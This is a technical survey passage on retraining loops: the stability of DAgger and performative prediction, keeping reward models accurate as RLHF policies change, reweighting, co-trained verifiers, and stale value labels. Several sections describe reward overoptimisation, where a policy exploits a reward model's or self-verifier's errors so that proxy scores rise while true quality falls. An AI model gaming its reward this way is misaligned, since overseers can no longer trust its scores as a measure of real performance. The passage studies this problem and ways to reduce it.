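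1. The nth policy is already the best fit to the first n − 1 batches. A new batch can move it only by differing from the old ones, and that difference changes the gradient by at most βSₙ.
2. The n batches together have a curvature of at least nα, so the policy moves by at most θSₙ/n.
3. Adding the new policy to the average gives Sₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − (1 − θ)/n) × Sₙ.
4. If θ is below 1, Sₙ shrinks in proportion to n^(θ − 1), and the extra cost shrinks with its square.

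The closer the constant is to 1 from below, the more rounds it takes to shrink the second term of the bound. Halving that term takes twice as many rounds at θ = 0.5 and 32 times as many at θ = 0.9. Above 1 the term grows, and the two-step problem shows that the last policy can get that bad. But a constant above 1 does not make failure certain, because it measures only the size of the reaction, not its direction. In the example with θ = −2, the constant is 2, yet pooling finds the perfect policy by round four.

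### Two repairs and their costs

An engineer can lower the constant by having the expert act at randomly chosen steps of the rollouts. Cheng and Boots prove that if the expert acts at each step with a fixed probability q, this multiplies the constant by at most 1 − qᵀ, the chance that the learner acts at least once in a T-step rollout.

For a constant of 10 and a horizon of 100, that guarantee requires the expert to take more than 99.8% of the actions. This is the worst case, but even in the two-step problem the expert has to take 90% of them. Mixing also adds up to 2M × min(1, Tq) to the bound, where M is the largest extra cost per step, and further rounds do not reduce this addition. Once q exceeds 1/T, the addition is 2M, which is more than any policy can lose, so every policy satisfies the bound. The guarantee is informative only for short rollouts or for constants barely above 1.

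The other repair is to regularise towards the expert by adding a penalty to the training loss, for example λ times the learner's average error on the expert's states. The penalty adds curvature without making the data more sensitive to the policy, so the constant falls from θ to θ/(1 + λ). In the two-step problem the expert stays at 0, so the penalty is λx² and the loop settles once λ exceeds 9. With λ = 19 the constant is 0.5, and the expert's data carry 95% of the training weight. In ordinary DAgger with rounds of equal size, the expert's first batch makes up only 5% of the pool after 20 rounds.

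This repair adds no error in the two-step problem, because the perfect policy also fits the expert's data perfectly. In general, the bound on the remaining error grows by a factor of about 1 + λ. When the penalty is the distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, the factor is only (1 + λ)/(1 + λ/C), where C depends on the problem and is usually above 1. With λ = 19 and C = 2, the factor is about 1.9 instead of 20. Cheng and Boots consider this repair better than mixing, because the factor multiplies an error that a larger class of policies can make small, while mixing adds a fixed amount of error regardless of the class.

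### Performative prediction

The same ratio appears in performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. The bank then retrains on the outcomes. Both the customers and their outcomes can change with the model, so the theory covers stale labels as well as covariate shift.

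Perdomo and colleagues analyse retraining on the latest data only. They measure how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model (its sensitivity) and how fast the loss gradient changes with the data (its smoothness). Retraining converges if

(sensitivity × smoothness) / curvature < 1

The product in the numerator corresponds to Cheng and Boots's β. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by at most this ratio, so a hundredfold reduction takes at most 10 rounds at a ratio of 0.5 and 47 at 0.9, ignoring sampling noise. If the ratio is 1 or more, or the loss lacks curvature or smoothness, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature in the network's parameters, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses of this kind by changing the assumption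 about how the data respond to the model.

The limit of this process is a stable model, one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. This may not be the optimal model, which has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check. You can retrain a model once on its own data and see whether it changes, whereas checking optimality requires comparing its loss with the loss every other model would have on its own data.

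A stable model can even have the highest loss of any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to such a model for any ratio between 0.5 and 1. Cheng and Boots's bound rules this out in imitation learning as long as ε_local is small. A stable policy is by definition the best fit to its own states, so it has a low loss if the learner can fit the expert well on any policy's states. If the learner cannot, retraining may converge to a bad policy.

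### Work from 2026 on strong feedback

Two papers from 2026 deal with ratios above 1. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a random mixture of the models from all rounds becomes stable at any ratio if the training method has vanishing regret and the losses are bounded. The mixture picks one of the saved models at random each time it is used. Pooled retraining with a strongly convex loss meets these conditions. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable above a ratio of 1, according to a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

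In their example, a forecast between 0 and 1 determines the outcome, which is 0 if the forecast is above ½ and 1 otherwise. If the first forecast is 0, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecasts overshoot, alternating between 0 and 1 forever. Pooling all the outcomes fixes this. The forecasts are then 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½, the best possible forecast.

The theorem is little help with a runaway. Suppose we cap the policies in the two-step problem at 100. With θ = 10, pooled training then gives 1, 10, 55, 100, 100 and so on, and the mixture soon consists almost entirely of 100s. The mixture is stable because those policies reach state 1,000, where no permitted policy fits the expert's action better than 100 does. But its cost is nearly 810,000, the highest the cap allows.

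*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses regularisation instead. Suppose a video's watch time equals its quality plus b times its predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. With a penalty of strength δ on the size of the predictions, retraining on the latest data converges whenever b is between 0 and 1 + δ, so a large enough δ makes it converge for any positive b. The final predictions equal quality divided by 1 + δ − b. With b = 3 and δ = 6, they are a quarter of the true quality, but they still rank the videos correctly. This is enough for a platform that only needs a ranking, but a car that turned its wheel only a quarter as far as it should would leave the road.

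Hardt also finds a case in which keeping old data greatly slows improvement. A language model trains repeatedly on a mixture of real text and text from its own latest version. If each round uses a new training set that is 10% real text, the difference between the model's predictions and the real distribution falls by 10% a round and halves in seven rounds. If the engineer instead adds each round's mixture to a pool and deletes nothing, the difference falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving it then takes more than 1,000 rounds when the starting pool is as large as one round's additions. The pool keeps every earlier model's mistakes as training targets. DAgger's pool does not have this fault, because its labels come from an expert. An engineer should be more willing to drop or relabel old rounds when an earlier version of the learner supplied the labels.

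### Evidence from simulations and a robot

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, tested whether unstable runs occur in practice and whether regularisation steadies them. They estimated the stability constant between rounds by dividing how far the best fit to the latest data moved by how far the policy moved. In the two-step problem with θ = 10, the policy moves from 1 to 10 and the best fit from 10 to 100, so the estimate is 90/9 = 10. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because the constant describes the worst case.

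At each update, their algorithm multiplies the regularisation by 1 + t × (estimate − 1), where t is a small number. With t = 0.01 and an estimate of 3, the regularisation rises by 2%. It falls when the estimate is below 1. The regularisation pulls the policy's weights towards zero, not towards the expert's data.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, using a linear policy trained over 100 rounds. With a weak push, DAgger and two gradient-based methods performed about as well as the expert. With a push five times as strong, DAgger's performance swung between rounds. Adaptive regularisation steadied it in most of ten trials with different starting angles. One of the gradient-based methods, which takes a single small step per round, was steady without adaptive regularisation.

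On a simulated two-legged walker with its control forces raised fivefold, the performance of all three methods swung throughout 300 rounds without regularisation, but steadied after about 200 with it. On a one-legged hopper with the same settings, regularisation also reduced the swings, but the hopper travelled less far on average. Lee and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty produces a policy that mostly just satisfies the penalty. They chose settings in which the methods would fail, so the experiments show that training can be unstable even with simple policies, but not how often this happens.

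Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, found that DAgger can also fail when the policy is too simple to fit the expert's labels on all the states it visits. In their simulation, an object had to move to a target, and it was four times as heavy in one region of the map. The expert used a different linear rule in each region, but its own path never entered the heavy one. Plain imitation therefore had to learn only one rule, and it matched the expert. DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, so its training data contained labels from both rules. A single linear policy could not fit them, and DAgger never reached the expert's performance. Cheng and Boots cite this work as evidence that performance need not improve steadily over the rounds.

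The same team gives an example in which pooling makes an early mistake permanent. A policy must always choose "left" or always choose "right" at three forks in a row, and left is better. The expert chooses left at the first fork, but one time in four it ends up on the right-hand branch by chance, and there it chooses right twice. A first policy trained on a single demonstration therefore has a one in four chance of learning "right". If it does, every later rollout takes the right-hand branch and adds one "left" label and two "right" labels, so "right" always keeps its majority. With ten starting demonstrations, the chance of learning "right" falls to about one in 2,400. Collecting more demonstrations before the first round is therefore an easy way to guard against this fault.

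The team also had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. Each person gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy, and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, in two rounds, to train another. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with labelled attempts about 40%. The robot's attempts reached awkward positions that needed complicated corrections, which made the data harder to fit. The labels were also poor. When five of the people labelled videos of their own demonstrations, their labels correlated with their actual movements at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward motion. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed, and more rounds would not have removed either.

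The type of learner matters too. On 100 random grid mazes with a simulated expert, DAgger clearly beat plain imitation with a linear learner, but the two performed about equally with deep decision trees that could represent the expert.

### Choosing between the last policy and the best

When the stability constant is below 1, choosing the last policy adds little statistical error. With m samples in every round, Cheng and Boots find that training noise gives the last policy an error of order 1/m, and that picking the best policy from noisy scores gives a similar error. Larger batches in later rounds remove this error for the last policy. To pick the best policy, the engineer needs either large batches in every round or a saved copy of every policy and a large separate test.

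Much of the data for that test already exists. For example, the rollouts collected in round 7 come from a policy that has not yet trained on them, so they are a fair test of that policy as long as the expert did not take any of the actions. Only the policy trained after the final round has no score. The loss on the pooled data cannot replace this test, because most of that data comes from states that other policies visited.

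When policies are compared on small tests, the highest score is usually too high. Suppose 20 policies all succeed 70% of the time and each has 50 test rollouts. The highest score among them will be about 82% on average, by chance. If the engineer compares an earlier policy's winning score with a fresh score for the last policy, the earlier policy will look better when it is not. Both policies need fresh rollouts for a fair comparison.

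The number of rollouts needed to compare policies depends on the smallest difference that matters. To detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 40% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 20 rollouts of each policy. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 300 each, or 6,000 for all 20 policies. A small test is enough to catch a run that has gone badly wrong, so a large one is worthwhile only if a difference of a few percentage points matters.

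This suggests a rule:

1. Save every policy, and record its score on the rollouts of its own round.
2. After the last round, test the last policy and the two or three highest-scoring earlier ones on fresh rollouts from the same starting conditions.
3. If the scores have levelled off and the estimated stability constant is below 1, use the last policy unless an earlier one beats it by more than the margin of error.
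4. If the scores are still swinging or the estimate is above 1, use whichever policy does best in the fresh test, and regularise towards the expert's data before running more rounds.

For neural networks, the distance between two policies' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they behave, so the estimate in steps 3 and 4 is rougher. Like Hardt, an engineer can measure distances between outputs instead, for example by comparing the actions that two policies choose on a fixed set of states.

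Choosing a saved policy at random for each rollout avoids the test, but the average cost can be very high. In the two-step problem with θ = 10, it is about a million after four rounds, while one test rollout of each policy would have been enough to identify the first policy, which has a cost of 81.

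## Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes

A reward model learns from an earlier policy's outputs, so its label error can rise as the policy changes. To correct this, engineers have tried collecting fresh labels, reweighting the old ones, and training the reward model alongside the policy.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model in four steps:

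1. The starting policy, π₁, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A person marks the better answer.
3. The engineer trains a reward model, R, to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers get higher scores from R.

In step 3, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers determines a probability:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

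An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices people made. In step 4, engineers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and π₁, which keeps the policy's answers close to the kind R was trained on.

Every comparison in step 3 is between two answers from π₁. After the first update in step 4, R is scoring a different policy.

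### Why more of the old data is not enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, explains why even a very large set of comparisons from π₁ generally does not solve the problem. A reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data. A different set of answers would have a different best approximation.

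Suppose, for example, that the true quality of an answer is 6x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. Quality then rises up to 300 words and falls after that. The reward model can only fit a straight line, so its score is wx for some number w. The first policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. In that range, another hundred words adds about 4 points of quality, so the best fit is a w of about 4. A million more comparisons of short answers would only make this estimate more precise. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer. Going from 500 to 600 words lowers true quality by 5 points, but the reward model still raises the score by about 4.

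If the reward model could represent 6x − x², the same parameters would be best for both policies, and it could learn them from enough comparisons of short answers. The persistent error comes from covariate shift combined with a model that is too simple. Limited data causes a further error, because even a flexible model learns little about kinds of answer it has rarely seen.

Ackermann and colleagues built a small version of this problem, in which an action is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks. Their reward model, a network with only four hidden units, ranked the first policy's actions well, but its accuracy soon fell as the policy changed. The policy's true reward rose and then declined.

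### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of these for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each one. The gold model then scored the policies' answers.

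They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

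The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and falls back to its starting value when the divergence reaches about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

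Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect two kinds of error. Some of the reward model's error is like random noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose scores were raised by noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow normal distributions, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. This noise reduces the gain but cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, and associate this with β.

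Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

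More comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

average gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

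where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. The formula also gives a guide to how far to optimise. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

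Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew much more slowly than M or √M. For their smallest reward model, curves in √log M and log M fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.990. √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger models. The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the answers' quality, so its limit does not apply to an engineer who reads the optimised policy's outputs and collects the next labels on them.

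### Fresh labels in every round

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of doing this. Suppose the engineer divides a total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold score. They don't reduce the noise in α, but they delay the fall in the gold score. In the invented example above, four rounds over the same total distance would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 4.3. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it implies that k rounds, each stopped at its best point, would produce k times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds and left this for others to test.

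Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter model simulated the human labels. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge labelled them.
2. The team trained a new reward model, always from the same starting network.
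3. They trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a very light KL penalty.
4. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

They ran four random seeds for the configuration that restarted the policy and used only the latest labels and reward model, and eight for every other configuration.

When each round's policy started again from the original one, fresh labels helped however the team used them. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank from round to round, but some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. For most methods, the improvements faded after three rounds.

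Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the accumulated labels: pool them all, keep only the latest round, or draw a sample from all rounds that is no larger than one round's data. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. Pooling is safe here, unlike for value labels, because the judge never changes and its preference between two answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

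Pooling may have an advantage mostly because it provides more data. By round four, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the other two had 1,000 each. Wolf and colleagues favour this explanation, which also fits the earlier finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. The sample and the latest round were the same size, so comparing them is the fairest test of old labels against new ones, and the older labels did no harm in that comparison. The experiment does not show whether 4,000 fresh labels would beat 4,000 pooled ones.

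The team also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these clearly beat using the newest reward model. With the larger models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked nearly as well as pooling the data by round four. Both methods require every saved reward model to score every answer during training.

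Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most robust option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy and trained the reward model on a sample of the data, the policy overoptimised again in round two. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had new labels for its outputs. With the same data and reward models, the policy improved steadily when it was restarted each round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, which means that the policy's answers had become less varied. If a policy always writes nearly the same bad answer, there are no better answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce, even with an accurate reward model.

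A compromise is to start each round from the average of the weights of the last round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily over the four rounds but remained worse than with restarting, and the worst runs did not recover. The method did better with the larger reward model. The drawback of restarting is that each round discards the policy's progress and the next has to repeat it. That repetition is probably why pooling suits restarting, since the new policy produces the kinds of answer labelled in earlier rounds before it produces new ones.

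These experiments used small models and a simulated judge whose preferences were always consistent, so the effects may not be the same size with human judges and larger models. Repeated rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds, so the stability condition from performative prediction generally fails.

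Fresh labels cost less when the policy's users supply them. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that works advertisements into its answers. In each round, they collect clicks on the current policy's answers, retrain a model that predicts clicks, and use its predictions to train the next policy. They retrain the predictor because a fixed one would become less accurate as the answers changed. Their experiments used a language model in place of real users, so they do not show how noisy real clicks would be.

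### Reweighting the old labels

If new labels are too expensive, an engineer can make the old ones count differently. Let L(a, b) be the reward model's average loss on a pair of answers to one prompt. The aim is a low loss on pairs from the current policy, π₂, but the labelled pairs come from π₁. Multiplying and dividing by the old probabilities gives

average loss on π₂'s pairs = Σ π₂(a) π₂(b) L(a, b)

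= Σ π₁(a) π₁(b) × w(a, b) × L(a, b)

with the weight

w(a, b) = [π₂(a) / π₁(a)] × [π₂(b) / π₁(b)]

The second line is an average over the old pairs, so the engineer can estimate it from existing labels. Statisticians call this importance weighting. If π₂ is three times as likely as π₁ to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. The person's preference does not appear in the weight because it is the same under both policies. The method therefore corrects covariate shift but cannot fix stale labels. It also needs π₁'s probability for every answer, so the engineer must have kept the original policy.

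Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the weighted fit approaches the best possible fit for the current policy. In their small problem with many peaks, they retrained the reward model with these weights after every 200,000 samples and came close to the best policy in three stages, without any new labels.

Long answers can make the weights too large to use reliably. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. If π₂ gives each token a probability only 1.02 times as high as π₁ does, then over 200 tokens the ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The weight for a pair of such answers is the product of their two ratios, or about 2,750. A few pairs can then outweigh thousands of others, and the result depends on which pairs happen to be in the sample. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound in which the sampling error is proportional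 to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of pairs. Keeping that error the same when W rises from 1 to 2,750 would take about 7.6 million times as many pairs.

The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0.25 turns a weight of 2,750 into about 7. This makes training steadier, but the weighted loss no longer correctly estimates the loss on π₂'s answers. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing examples, even when the weights are exact. In the invented answer-length example, a policy that writes at most 150 words produces no 500-word answers to weight more heavily.

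For language models, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights much further. They first capped them at 10 by comparing π₂ with a mixture of the two policies, then raised them to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore about 1.002. A pair would have to be about e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy for its weight to fall to 0.9, so for most purposes the labels counted almost equally.

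The full method still did well. It retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples of reinforcement learning, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the results. When summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds. Three other policies, each run once, also improved, by 9 to 28 percentage points. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. Retraining the reward model added 19% to the running time.

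The method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage measures distance from the policy at the start of that stage instead of from π₁. The team tested the parts separately on the summarising task, with one run each:

| Training method | Wins against the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
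| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

At three stages, the new KL penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, and the retrained reward model adds the other 4.2. At two stages, the retrained reward model adds only 1.1 points, which is less than the usual difference between seeds. The 4.2 points may not come from the importance weights, because none of these runs retrains the reward model with every weight set to 1. A newly trained reward model will have somewhat different flaws from the old one, which could by itself stop the policy from exploiting the same flaw throughout training. The theory of importance weighting is sound, but these experiments are better evidence for moving the KL penalty than for using the weights.

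### Updating the two models together

Another way to avoid new human labels is to obtain them from the training process. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a policy which has just trained on the reward model's preferences is better than it was before. Their loop has three steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking with DPO, a method that learns directly from preferred and rejected answers.
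2. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The new policy's answer counts as the preferred one.
3. The reward model trains on these pairs, together with some of the pairs it ranked in step 1.

The team uses two checks to guard against bad updates. It keeps the policy saved during step 1 that most often beats its predecessor according to the reward model, and stops if that policy wins less than 60% of the time. Before step 3, it discards any pair in which the reward model scores the old answer higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores.

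An 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with answers judged by GPT-4. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used more of the data to train the policy. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of preferences, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, with nearly all of the gain coming from reasoning questions. A different policy trained for one round with the updated reward model had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 42.0% using the original reward model.

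The assumption in step 2 is true only while the policy is improving. If the new policy writes the better answer to 75% of prompts, a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the reward model can still learn from the majority. If the policy has begun to overoptimise and is better on only 40%, most of the labels are wrong, and training teaches the reward model to prefer the fault that the policy is exploiting. Neither check would reliably catch this, because both use the reward model's own scores, which are high for the faulty answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation may occur if the loop continues without limit. Both models improved again when the researchers ran a second round of the whole procedure, but they had restarted each model from its original version and used the first-round models only to generate data.

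PRIME, another method from 2025, updates the reward model with labels that do not depend on the reward model's opinion. It applies to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a whole answer is

β × log(reward model's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of the answer)

where β is a fixed scale. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so every token gets its own score. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token earns β log 2, or 0.69β. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of score, shows that training it only on whether complete answers are correct is enough to produce useful scores for individual steps. It outperformed a strong method that labels each step by trying out continuations,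 with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains this reward model on the same batch of answers it uses to train the policy. In each batch, the current policy writes several answers to each problem, the checker marks them right or wrong, and the reward model learns from the marks. The policy then trains on both the reward model's token scores and the marks. Another survey, *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), describes the advance as moving token scores from the evaluation of finished answers into training itself.

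The reward model in PRIME therefore always has examples from the current policy, labeled by an independent checker. As long as the checker is right, this keeps the reward model from gradually learning to reward the policy's mistakes. Individual token scores can still be wrong, because a checker that checks only the final answer also accepts answers that are correct by luck.

For tasks without a checker, demonstrations can provide the independent evidence. In each round, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a reward model to distinguish an expert's actions from those of all the learner's past policies, then trains the next policy to score well under that reward model. Including every past policy stops the learner from returning to a fault that the reward model has learned to recognise. Because the expert's demonstrations stay the same, the reward model cannot drift towards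 whatever the latest policy does.

### Refreshing a model with its own labels

The source of the labels matters even when all the outputs are new. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied Scale-RAE, an image generator that can also judge images. They asked it whether each image matched the prompt and used the strength of its "yes" as the reward for training it to generate images. Three separate models, trained on people's preferences between images, served as outside judges.

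In one condition, Chen and Pan froze the verifier, the part of the model that judged the images. The verifier's scores rose in all five runs while the outside judges' scores fell. Performance on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, dropped by 7.6 percentage points. The policy had found images that the verifier scored too highly. They still looked normal and varied, but details were wrong; for example, a white truck became a van.

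In another condition, the verifier shared its trainable weights with the generator, so training one also changed the other. The GenEval score then fell by 9.4 points. Chen and Pan also tested the verifier on a fixed set of good and bad images from before training. Its chance of ranking a good image above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%, while the frozen verifier stayed at 81%. Freezing the verifier prevents this damage but leaves it increasingly out of date as the generator changes.

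The researchers measured how out of date the frozen verifier had become by comparing its ranking of the current policy's images with the outside judges' ranking. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. The verifier's accuracy on the fixed images stayed the same, so it did not reveal this decline.

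Chen and Pan then retrained the verifier after every 2,000 training steps and froze it again each time. They used new images from the current policy, with the verifier's own outputs as labels. Each retraining brought a brief recovery, but the highest correlation in each round fell steadily, from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. The data had no gap in coverage because the images came from the current policy, but the labels reproduced the verifier's existing errors.

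Mutual-Taught's labels are less circular because they come from the order in which the policies were produced. That order is informative as long as training improves the policy. This may explain why its reward model improved on an outside test while the image verifier did not, although the two experiments also differ in task, models and number of updates.

A small number of outside labels was enough to reverse the decline. Chen and Pan let the verifier update along with the policy for 250 steps, froze it, and then had the outside judges score one image in 16. In the full version of their method, the judges score the images whose ratings seem most inflated, and the errors this reveals are used to correct the scores of other images. The full version also has the verifier judge each image with several levels of noise added.

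| Source of the reward | Share of images scored from outside | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 49.5% |
| Locked verifier alone | None | 44.9% |
| Locked verifier and outside judges, simple version | 1/16 | 54.4% |
| Locked verifier and outside judges, full method | 1/16 | 60.2% |
| The same outside judges alone | All | 51.5% |
| A separate vision-language model alone | All | 56.0% |

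The simple version gained 9.5 points over the locked verifier alone, so most of the improvement came from adding the outside scores. A KL penalty weak enough for the policy to learn did not stop the outside judges' scores from falling, and with a stronger penalty the policy learned little. The full method also beat the starting model on a second image generator, Show-o2, where the locked verifier alone had again made performance worse.

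Training worked better when the outside judges scored one image in 16 than when they scored every image. When they scored every image, the scores they gave rose about four times as much as under the full method, but GenEval improved by only 2 points over the starting model. The judges are also trained reward models, so a policy can overoptimise against them. Independent labels help because their errors differ from the verifier's, but an engineer still has to check those labels against a test that isn't used in training.

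## Using value and advantage labels computed from an earlier policy

Preference labels can stay in the pool from round to round, but value labels become outdated when the policy changes. Suppose a laundry robot is holding a shirt by one corner. From there, the first policy folds the shirt 30% of the time and the retrained policy 80% of the time, so the first policy's value label of 0.3 is 0.5 too low for the retrained policy.

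Advantages go stale in the same way. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of state s. Q(s, a) is here the expected reward when the policy takes action a first and then continues as usual, not the cost with the expert in control that it stood for earlier. If the robot put the shirt down and gripped it again, the first policy would then succeed 45% of the time, so regripping has an advantage of 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. The new policy would succeed 70% of the time after regripping but 80% without it, so the advantage is now −0.10. Training the new policy on a dataset that still marks regripping as better than usual will teach it to do something worse than what it already does. AggreVaTe's labels avoid this problem because the same expert finishes every rollout, but in reinforcement learning there is usually no such expert.

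### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Old advantages are still the right labels for working out whether a new policy is better than the old one. With J now standing for expected total reward, the performance difference lemma gives

J(new) − J(old) = the sum over t of the average of A_old(s, a), over the new policy's states and actions at step t

Every advantage on the right is the old policy's, but the average is over the new policy's states, and the engineer only has rollouts from the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values can predict another's performance well when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do. Old labels can therefore support only a small change of policy.

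Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, called conservative policy iteration:

1. Run the current policy π and estimate the advantages of the actions it could take.
2. Find a policy π′ that usually picks high-advantage actions in the states π visits.
3. Form the mixture π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′, which follows π′ with probability α at each step and π otherwise.
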